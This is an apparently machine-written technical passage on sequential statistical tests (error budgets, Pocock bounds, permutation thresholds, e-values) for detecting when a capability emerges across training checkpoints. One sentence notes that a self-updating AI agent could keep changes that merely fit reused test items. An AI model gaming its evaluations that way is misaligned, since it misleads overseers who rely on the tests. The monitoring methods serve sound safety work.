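A developer who wants to pause training when a capability appears has to decide at each checkpoint without seeing the later ones. Cluster tests don't suit this because they need the whole series. A cluster that includes the newest checkpoint may still be growing, and the threshold it is compared with comes from shuffled full-length series. The developer could rerun the test on the series so far at each checkpoint, but every rerun adds another chance of a false positive. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) explains that looking at the data early and then collecting more invalidates the usual error guarantee unless the analysis corrects for it.

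The simplest correction is an error budget. The developer plans T looks and gives each its own significance level, so that the levels add up to the tolerated total:

α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T = 0.05

Splitting the 0.05 level equally over all 154 Pythia checkpoints is the Bonferroni correction, and requires an accuracy of about 0.62 on 200 items. Any split of the level is valid however the looks depend on each other, so every look can use the same items. With 20 looks, one every 7,000 steps, each has a level of 0.0025 and the required accuracy falls to about 0.60.

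Fewer looks don't always give an earlier alarm. If accuracy rises from 0.50 by 0.01 every 1,000 steps, it reaches 0.60 at step 10,000, but the next of the 20 looks comes at step 14,000. Testing every checkpoint would typically detect the rise by step 13,000. The developer can also give more of the budget to the part of training where smaller models acquired the capability, as long as they fix the split before the run starts.

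A monitor that goes off before the onset has used only checkpoints without the capability, so later effects can't have caused the false alarm. This is an advantage over analysing a finished run, where later effects can cause false alarms before the onset if the correction has only weak control.

The budget is safe with reused items only if the results don't influence training. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) splits an error budget over successive updates that an AI agent makes to itself, and requires new test data for each update. Otherwise the agent could keep changes that happen to suit the old test items. The same applies to a developer who changes the training data after seeing a probe's scores. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) allows reuse by revealing only whether each update passed and dividing the budget over every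 possible history of such decisions. Each history's share soon becomes very small, since ten yes-or-no decisions have 1,024 possible histories.

Splitting the false-alarm budget evenly across looks is stricter than necessary when the looks are correlated. Group-sequential methods from clinical trials account for this correlation. Pocock's method, a common one, tests each of five equally spaced looks at about 0.016 instead of 0.01. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) uses it to evaluate a single model on growing batches of items and stop once the answer is clear. Pocock's formula assumes each look adds data about the same unchanging model, but each checkpoint is a different network.

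For checkpoints, shuffled labels can replace the formula. Whenever a new checkpoint arrives, the developer extends every shuffled series, using the same shuffles as before. If the plan allots 2 of the 5 percentage points to the first five looks, the developer keeps the first four thresholds unchanged and sets the fifth so that no more than 2% of the shuffled series have crossed a threshold in any of the five looks.

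### Multiplying evidence over checkpoints

E-values can combine several weak results in a row into strong evidence, which error budgets can't do because they treat each look separately. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when there is no effect. If there is no effect, it therefore reaches 20 at most 5% of the time.

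A simple e-value for a probe compares how probable its answers would be if its true accuracy were 0.52 and if it were 0.50. For k correct answers out of n independent items, it is

E = 1.04ᵏ × 0.96ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With 113 of 200 correct, E is 2.4, which is weak evidence. If the developer tests each checkpoint on new items, they can multiply the e-values. Four checkpoints in a row with 113 correct answers give a product of about 34, which is above 20. If the probe's accuracy is only at chance, the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter when the developer stops testing.

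*E-values* (2019) states that, to be multiplied, each e-value has to be valid given all the earlier results. Reusing test items normally violates this condition. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the probe guesses but gives the same answers to the same 200 items at every checkpoint. If it gets 103 or more right, each e-value is above 1, and the product will pass 20 within 38 checkpoints. This false alarm happens for about 36% of item sets, when the rate should be at most 5%. Only the test items have to be new, so the probe can still train on old ones.

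With reused items, the developer can average e-values instead of multiplying them, because an average with weights fixed in advance is valid however the e-values depend on each other. For 154 equally weighted checkpoints, the sum of the e-values so far has to reach 154 × 20 = 3,080, which is much harder when each result is weak.

Multiplication makes late onsets slower to detect. While the probe is guessing, E is typically about 0.85, so after 50 checkpoints the product is around 0.0003. Later evidence has to make up this loss before it can raise an alarm. To avoid this, the developer can start a new product at every checkpoint and average them all with equal weights of 1/154. An alarm is then certain once any one product reaches 3,080, which takes at most ten checkpoints with 113 correct answers each. The example above needed only four, but with averaging, ten are enough however late the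 capability appears.

None of these methods corrects for looking in several places at each checkpoint, a problem that *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* describes in searches for new particles. A developer who monitors 12 layers therefore also has to divide the false-alarm budget among them. With a separate e-value for each layer, an alarm would require a product of 240 instead of 20.

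Automatic change detectors that adapt their thresholds during monitoring often lack a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Change Point Detection with Adaptive Thresholding and Interpretability*, present one that gave at least 48% fewer false positives on average than common alternatives. They describe its threshold as a calibration rule rather than a test with a guaranteed error rate, partly because successive windows of data overlap. A developer who applied such a detector to checkpoints would have to measure its false-alarm rate on runs that never gain the capability.
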